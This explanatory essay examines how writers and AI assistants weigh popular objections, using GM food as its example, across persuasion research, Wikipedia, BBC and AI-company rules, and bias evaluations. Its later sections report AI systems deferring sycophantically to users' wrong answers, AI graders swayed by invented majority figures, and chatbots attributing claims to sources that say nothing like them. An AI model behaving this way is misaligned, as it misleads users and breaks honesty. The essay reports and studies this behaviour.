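Research on persuasion suggests that a text's persuasiveness depends partly on whether it answers an objection or only mentions it. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of about a hundred comparisons between one-sided messages, which gave only the arguments for a position, and two-sided messages, which also mentioned arguments against it. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones when they refuted the opposing arguments, and less persuasive when they only mentioned them. Both differences were small, with average correlations below 0.1, and in advertising, mentioning opposing arguments without refuting them did not detectably reduce persuasiveness.

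An article that explains why a food is safe and then adds "but critics say it causes allergies" is an unrefuted two-sided message. On O'Keefe's averages, it would persuade slightly fewer readers than an article that left the critics out, and an article that answered them would persuade slightly more. Answering the critics also makes the article more informative, which matters because most reporting doesn't aim to persuade. Whether to mention a failed objection at all therefore depends partly on whether the writer has room to answer it.

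Some objections have no good answer yet, and a writer who invents one to be more persuasive misleads readers. When people reported changes to their periods after COVID-19 vaccination in early 2021, an honest writer would have replied that hardly anyone had studied the question.

### Reports of what the public thinks

These experiments mostly varied what experts or named contrarians said about a subject. A sentence such as "57% of adults think GM food is unsafe" describes the public instead. Readers might leave their estimate of expert opinion unchanged, or they might assume that so many people would not be afraid if scientists agreed that the food was safe.

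A second experiment by Cook and colleagues came closer to this case. They showed people text from the Global Warming Petition Project, whose 31,000 signatures come almost entirely from people with no expertise in climate science. People who read it estimated expert agreement at 44.5% on average, compared with 54.5% in a control group. The text's overall effect was not statistically significant (p = .092), but the text appeared to lower estimates mainly among strong supporters of free markets. Warning people about fake experts beforehand, with an old cigarette advertisement that cited 20,679 physicians, largely removed this effect. But the petition presented its signatories as scientists, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to an ordinary opinion poll.

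Readers' comments on websites are another form of lay opinion. In *Science by social media* (2019), Lewandowsky, Cook and two colleagues varied both a blog post about climate change and the comments below it. When the comments rejected the post, participants thought fewer of its readers agreed with it, and this impression partly shaped their own beliefs. This suggests that signs of public opinion can influence people, at least when they come from other readers of the same page.

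Researchers could test how readers interpret these phrases directly by giving everyone the same article about the National Academies' review of GM crops. One group would read only the article, a second would also read that "critics say" the food is unsafe, a third would also see the poll figure, and a fourth would see the figure with a reply to the objection. Participants would then estimate how many specialists and how many members of the public think the food is safe, and say what they think themselves. If the poll figure changed only the estimates of public opinion, writers could report it with little risk of making the specialists look divided. If it also lowered the estimates for specialists, writers would need to include the specialists' view every time they reported the figure.

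### Rewriting "Many people worry that GM food is unsafe"

Until there is better evidence on this, a cautious writer can state the facts that readers would otherwise have to guess. For "Many people worry that GM food is unsafe", the first is who the people are and how many of them hold the view. Pew asked about almost exactly this worry in 2014, so its 57% is the best match, but the survey is old enough that the writer has to include the year. Pew's 2019 and Purdue's 2026 figures are newer, but they come from different questions.

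A first attempt might read: "In a 2014 survey by Pew Research Center, 57% of US adults said that genetically modified food was unsafe to eat." This replaces "many people" with a number and "worry" with what the respondents said. But a reader could still think that the 57% are probably right, or that specialists are divided too.

The next sentence should therefore summarize the evidence, and the National Academies' review is a better source for this than the survey in which 88% of AAAS scientists called the food safe.

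The reply should address the reason people are likely to have for their fear, which may well be unknown long-term effects, the most common worry about innovative foods in the 2026 European survey. Telling them that reviewers found no evidence of harm invites the response that it is too early to know. The National Academies' reviewers looked for slow-acting harm too, so the full version can say how:

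In a 2014 survey by Pew Research Center, 57% of US adults said genetically modified food was unsafe to eat. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no persuasive evidence that genetically modified crops had caused health problems. To look for slow-acting harm, the reviewers compared North America, where people had eaten food from these crops for about twenty years, with western Europe, where people had eaten very little of it. Cancer rates had changed in similar ways in both places, although the comparison could miss a small effect.

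The last clause makes the reply a little less reassuring, but it is accurate, and without it, a reader who thought of the point herself might distrust the rest. She may still think that twenty years is too short or that the reviewers were too trusting, but the passage gives her enough detail to know what she is disagreeing with.

This version is about ten times as long as the original sentence. If there is room for only one sentence, it could be: "Most US adults in a 2014 survey called GM food unsafe, but a 2016 National Academies review found no persuasive evidence that it had harmed people's health, even after about twenty years of use in North America."

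## Rules for editors and AI assistants, and how assistants perform

Anyone who writes about a popular objection has to decide how much weight to give it and how precisely to say who holds it. Wikipedia, the BBC, and the companies that make AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have written rules on both points.

### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia requires its editors to cover the significant published views on a subject in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, not their popularity among editors or the general public. A poll in which most adults call GM food unsafe is therefore not a reason to give the objection more space in an account of whether the food is safe.

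Editors can still use the poll elsewhere. Reliable sources have written a lot about public unease over GM food, so an article on the politics of GM food can describe that unease at length, as long as it also makes the scientific majority's view clear. By contrast, editors leave the modern flat-earth movement out of the main article on the Earth.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, gave editors a rule of thumb for judging how prominent a view is. If a majority holds the view, an editor should be able to support it with standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, an editor should be able to name prominent supporters. If only an extremely small minority holds it, it does not belong in Wikipedia, even if it is true, except perhaps in a side article.

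This rule keeps out useful information when outsiders know something that specialists have missed. If Wikipedia had existed in 1986, its editors would have had to leave out the Cumbrian farmers' warning about fenced sheep until somebody published it. But the rule also protects readers from the claims of thousands of volunteers who each think they have spotted something the experts overlooked.

Wikipedia editors call phrases such as "many people think" weasel words. Under the policy, editors test them by asking which people and how many. An editor may write "most people think" only if at least one published survey supports it. The style guide allows a vague phrase at the start of a paragraph if the rest of the paragraph identifies the people.

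Naming people does not always solve the problem. Wikipedia gives the example of a sentence that attributes the established account of the Holocaust to Simon Wiesenthal and then adds that David Irving disputes it. The sentence makes the two views look equally supported, when nearly every historian agrees with Wiesenthal.

Attribution can also make a fact look like an opinion. Editors should write that the sky is blue, not that a source believes it is. "The National Academies believe that GM food is safe" sounds more doubtful than a sentence about what the reviewers examined and found.

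### The BBC's rules

The BBC asks its staff for "due impartiality", meaning impartiality that suits the subject and what the audience is likely to expect. In its 2019 editorial guidelines, it told them they need not give minority views the same weight as the prevailing consensus.

In 2011 the BBC Trust, then the BBC's governing body, published a review of the broadcaster's science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He praised much of the coverage but thought staff had applied the impartiality rules too rigidly and given marginal opinions too much attention, for instance on global warming. The Trust accepted that an opposing view may well belong in a report, but said the report "must clearly communicate the degree of credibility that the view carries". In a 2014 follow-up, it reported that nearly 200 senior staff had attended workshops on the subject.

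That did not prevent a lapse in August 2017, when the former chancellor Nigel Lawson told Radio 4's *Today* programme that average world temperatures had, if anything, fallen slightly over the previous ten years. The presenter did not correct him, and the regulator Ofcom later ruled that the BBC had broken its accuracy rules. In 2018 the BBC told its journalists that balance did not require them to include people who deny climate change, just as they would not invite someone to deny the result of a football match.

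Under the 2019 guidelines, staff should also tell the audience about a contributor's affiliations, funding and viewpoint when these are relevant, information that the phrase "critics say" omits.

The BBC's rule gives popularity a small role that Wikipedia's does not. If most listeners share a fear about a food, they will expect a programme on that food to address it. This is a reason to raise the objection, but not to treat it as credible.

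### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior".

In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI told its models to describe the significant perspectives on a disputed topic, particularly those that reliable sources support, and to make clear which parts of an answer represented which view. These instructions resemble Wikipedia's, and under them a popular objection without reliable sources would get little weight.

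The same version also told models not to try to change anyone's mind. In OpenAI's example, a user says that the earth is flat, and the model cites the scientific consensus that it is roughly a sphere. The user insists and asks whether the model agrees. OpenAI's preferred answer was that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model is not there to persuade. OpenAI rejected an answer in which the model politely declined to agree on the grounds that the scientific consensus is clear.

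The preferred response does not answer the user's direct question, although it is reasonable not to keep arguing with someone who has already heard the evidence. An assistant that treated the safety of GM food the same way could leave a user thinking that safety was a matter of personal belief.

The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the rule titles in a later version of the spec. They include "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", both defaults that a user can change. These rules suggest that someone who simply asks whether GM food is safe should get an objective answer, while a student preparing for a debate can ask for the strongest case that it is dangerous.

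### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which it uses to train its AI assistant, Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be "calibrated", or as confident in a claim as the evidence and sound reasoning justify, even when this conflicts with the official position of a scientific or government body.

So an assistant is meant to weigh an objection by the evidence, whatever the public or the authorities think. For example, a calibrated assistant's answer about vaccines and autism should have stayed much the same when the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reworded its website on the subject. Under this rule, though, an assistant that overrates its own reasoning could side with a popular objection against specialists who understand the evidence better, a risk that Wikipedia avoids.

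On political and social topics, Anthropic asks Claude to try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This could mean consensus among specialists or among the public. The first reading fits better, because Anthropic asks for factual accuracy in the same sentence. On that reading, Claude should say what the reviews found about the safety of GM food. On the other, it should present that safety as an open question in the United States, as Bailey's behavioural criterion would require. Whether to make GM labels compulsory would be an open question on either reading.

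The constitution's rules on honesty cover some vague attribution, though it has no rule that Claude must name the people who hold a view. Anthropic says Claude should never try to create a false impression, whether through selective emphasis, misleading implicature or technically true statements. It also condemns "epistemic cowardice", giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. An assistant that wrote "critics say" to avoid telling a user that an objection had failed would break both rules.

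These rules depend on what the assistant is trying to do, so they are hard to apply to a stock phrase. A model might produce "critics say" only because the phrase is common in its training text, and readers would still be misled. Tillson made a similar complaint about defining directive teaching by the teacher's intentions. An editor can ask "which people, and how many?" without knowing why anyone wrote the sentence.

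Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. This helps Claude decide whether to mention a failed objection, because it draws attention to how many of the people asking have already heard it. For example, Claude should address the fear that genome-edited tomatoes are dangerous when people ask whether they are, but need not bring it up when people ask which tomatoes to grow on a balcony.

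The four sets of rules differ most in what gives an objection its weight:

| Rules | What sets an objection's weight | What to say about who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Prominence in reliable sources | Which people and how many, with a survey for "most people" |
| BBC | The prevailing consensus, the subject and the audience's expectations | A contributor's relevant affiliations, funding and viewpoint |
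| OpenAI, May 2024 | Mainly support from reliable sources | Which parts of the answer represent which view |
| Anthropic | Evidence and sound reasoning | Nothing specific, but no misleading implicature |

None of the four rules gives an objection more credibility because the public believes it. All of them let a writer describe a failed objection, so they would permit the rewritten sentences about GM food, which put the poll figure next to the reviewers' conclusion.

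### Anthropic's test of even-handedness

An AI company can check whether its models follow such rules by asking them many questions and scoring the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a test of this kind on six models. The researchers wrote 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. In each pair, they requested the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' health-care policy and one for the Republicans'.

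Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three measures. The first, even-handedness, is whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The second is whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, for instance with a sentence that begins "however". The third is whether the model being tested refuses to help.

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers that acknowledge opposing views | Refusals |
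|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Below 31% | Below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

All six models are now at least a year old, so the scores are weak evidence about current assistants. Among these models, those that acknowledged opposing views more often did not always score higher on even-handedness. Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views about as often as Grok 4 but scored 30 points lower on even-handedness. Gemini had the highest even-handedness score, although it acknowledged opposing views less often than four of the others.

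Anthropic's account of the scoring does not separate disputes about values from factual questions that the evidence has settled. Asking for equally strong evidence on both sides makes sense for a pair of prompts about whether taxes should rise, but less sense when the evidence is lopsided, and some of the prompts ask what research supports a position. Suppose one user asks what research shows that GM food is safe and another asks what research shows that it is dangerous. An accurate model will give the first user much stronger evidence. By the published description, that should lower its score, and the model could avoid this only by exaggerating the danger or understating the case for safety.

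A few such topics could noticeably change a model's score. There are nine pairs for each topic. If ten of the 150 topics turned on settled facts and an accurate model lost every pair on them, it would lose 90 of the 1,350 pairs, or 6.7 percentage points. That would take a score of 97% down to about 90%, close to GPT-5's. (The ten topics are invented, and there is no sign that this is why GPT-5 scored lower.)

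A related problem is that rewarding answers for acknowledging opposing views probably gives credit whether or not the acknowledgment makes the answer more accurate. Adding "however, reviewers found no persuasive evidence of harm" to an essay on the dangers of GM food makes it more accurate, but adding "however, critics disagree" to an essay on the food's safety does not.

Reporting separate scores for questions about values and questions about facts would help. Suppose a test has 50 questions about values, where a good answer gives opposing views, and 50 about settled facts, where a good answer does not suggest that experts are divided. A model that handles every question correctly will give opposing views in 50% of its answers, about the same as a model that decides at random. With separate scores, however, the first model gets 100% on each kind of question and the second gets about 50%.

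Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its goals for Claude, but none of the test's three measures covers it. The company acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, that other measures could give quite different results, and that the test covers only single replies to short prompts.

### How far to trust an AI grader

To check its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 about 92% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time.

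GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 92% of pairs, only about ten points more than chance would produce. The even-handedness score averaged about 90% across the six models, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of them. The agreement between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also can't show that the standard was right. If both had learned to treat a one-sided answer on a settled fact as biased, they would make the same mistake and still agree.

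AI graders can also be swayed by majority preference alone. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2024), Koo and colleagues told models that 85% of people preferred one of two answers, then asked them to choose the better one. The figure was invented, but most of the models usually chose the answer it favoured. The models dated from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may be less susceptible. The experiment still gives a reason to remove poll figures and popularity claims from anything an AI judge reads, unless they are relevant to the question it has to answer.

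Majorities of other AI systems can have a similar effect. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) placed models in groups where the other members sometimes gave wrong answers to reasoning problems. The models often went along with the group, and how often they did so depended partly on the size of the majority. The researchers had chosen the wrong answers, so the number of members giving them carried no information about the problem.

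### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI published its own evaluation in October 2025, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, each worded in five ways that ran from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An AI grader looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political tone
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
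- covering the sides unequally
- refusing to engage

OpenAI's definitions come closer to separating facts from values. Under them, unequal coverage is a fault only where several legitimate perspectives exist, and dismissing a user's viewpoint is a fault only when it goes beyond factual disagreement. An assistant that calmly tells a user that the evidence does not support a link between vaccines and autism should therefore pass. But a grader that judged legitimacy by popularity would bring back the behavioural criterion.

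OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. The second figure is partly due to how rarely people ask about politics. If one conversation in 1,000 were political, a model biased in a tenth of those would show bias in only 0.01% of all conversations.

Since then, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) has presented tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which also covers honesty and factual accuracy. Testing a written rule directly helps here because the grader can check whether an answer matches the evidence instead of whether it resembles the answer given to the other side.

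### Vague attribution in AI writing

Wikipedia's editors see a lot of chatbot-written text, and their advice page on signs of AI writing lists the habits they have noticed, several of which matter for popular objections. Chatbots tend to add shallow comments about a subject's importance and sometimes attribute them vaguely to third parties. They also often place a subject amid wider "debates". For example, an October 2025 addition to an article about chatbots that imitate the dead said that the phenomenon "has generated debate about authenticity, consent" and its psychological effects, without identifying who was debating.

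The blog defaanged quotes another passage from the page, in which the editors say chatbots often exaggerate how many sources support an opinion. A chatbot may write that "scholars" hold a view but cite only one scholar, or present the view of one or two sources as widely held. A reader who believes this will overestimate how many people hold the view and may assume they reached it independently.

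Telling chatbots to name their sources is only a partial remedy. According to Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing, newer chatbots that can search the web may attribute a comment to a named source that says nothing like it. Readers can check a false claim about a named person, such as the film critic Roger Ebert, more easily than an invented "critics say", but it will convince more of the readers who don't check.

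The editors suggest that the vagueness arises because chatbots favour statistically common wording, so they tend to replace unusual details with general statements that would fit many subjects. For example, a chatbot might replace "57% of US adults in a 2014 Pew survey" with "many people worry", which fits almost any popular objection. Further training then adjusts the models towards prose that most people find agreeable, which may also make them less likely to state plainly that a popular belief is wrong.

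The list collects examples, so it cannot show how often chatbots write this way, or whether they do it more than people, whose writing they learned from. The editors may also mistake human writing for a chatbot's. They cite a study of German theses in which readers recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones. If 100 of every 1,000 texts came from a chatbot, such readers would correctly flag 57 of those and wrongly flag 324 human texts. Expert readers in another study did far better, catching 90% of AI texts and wrongly flagging 3.3% of human ones. With the same mix of texts, about three-quarters of those they flagged would be a chatbot's.

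### Repeating what people believe

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) tested whether models repeat popular errors, using *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse, probably because they were better at imitating what people write, including the mistakes.

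Those models came before today's assistants, and the test would miss much of what makes vague attribution misleading. It counts a reply as truthful if the reply contains no false statements, so a model can pass by declining to comment. "Some people believe that GM food is dangerous" would also pass because it is literally true, whatever readers conclude from it.

Some of an assistant's users also hold the objection themselves. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants and found that they often deferred to users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. Such an assistant would let each user's opinion decide how much weight an objection gets. For example, it would tell users who feared GM food that their concerns were reasonable, but tell everyone else that the food was safe.

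Researchers could test whether assistants create false balance by using questions on which somebody has already counted expert opinion, as Koehler did with economists. The economists on his panel nearly all agreed about the carbon tax but were split on the minimum wage. The researchers would ask an assistant about both, then have readers who saw only its answers guess how the economists had voted. If the readers guessed a similar split on both questions, the assistant would be making the economists look more divided about the carbon tax than they were. The researchers could then tell the assistant that most of the public disagrees with the economists and ask again, to see whether a popular objection changes how it describes their views.
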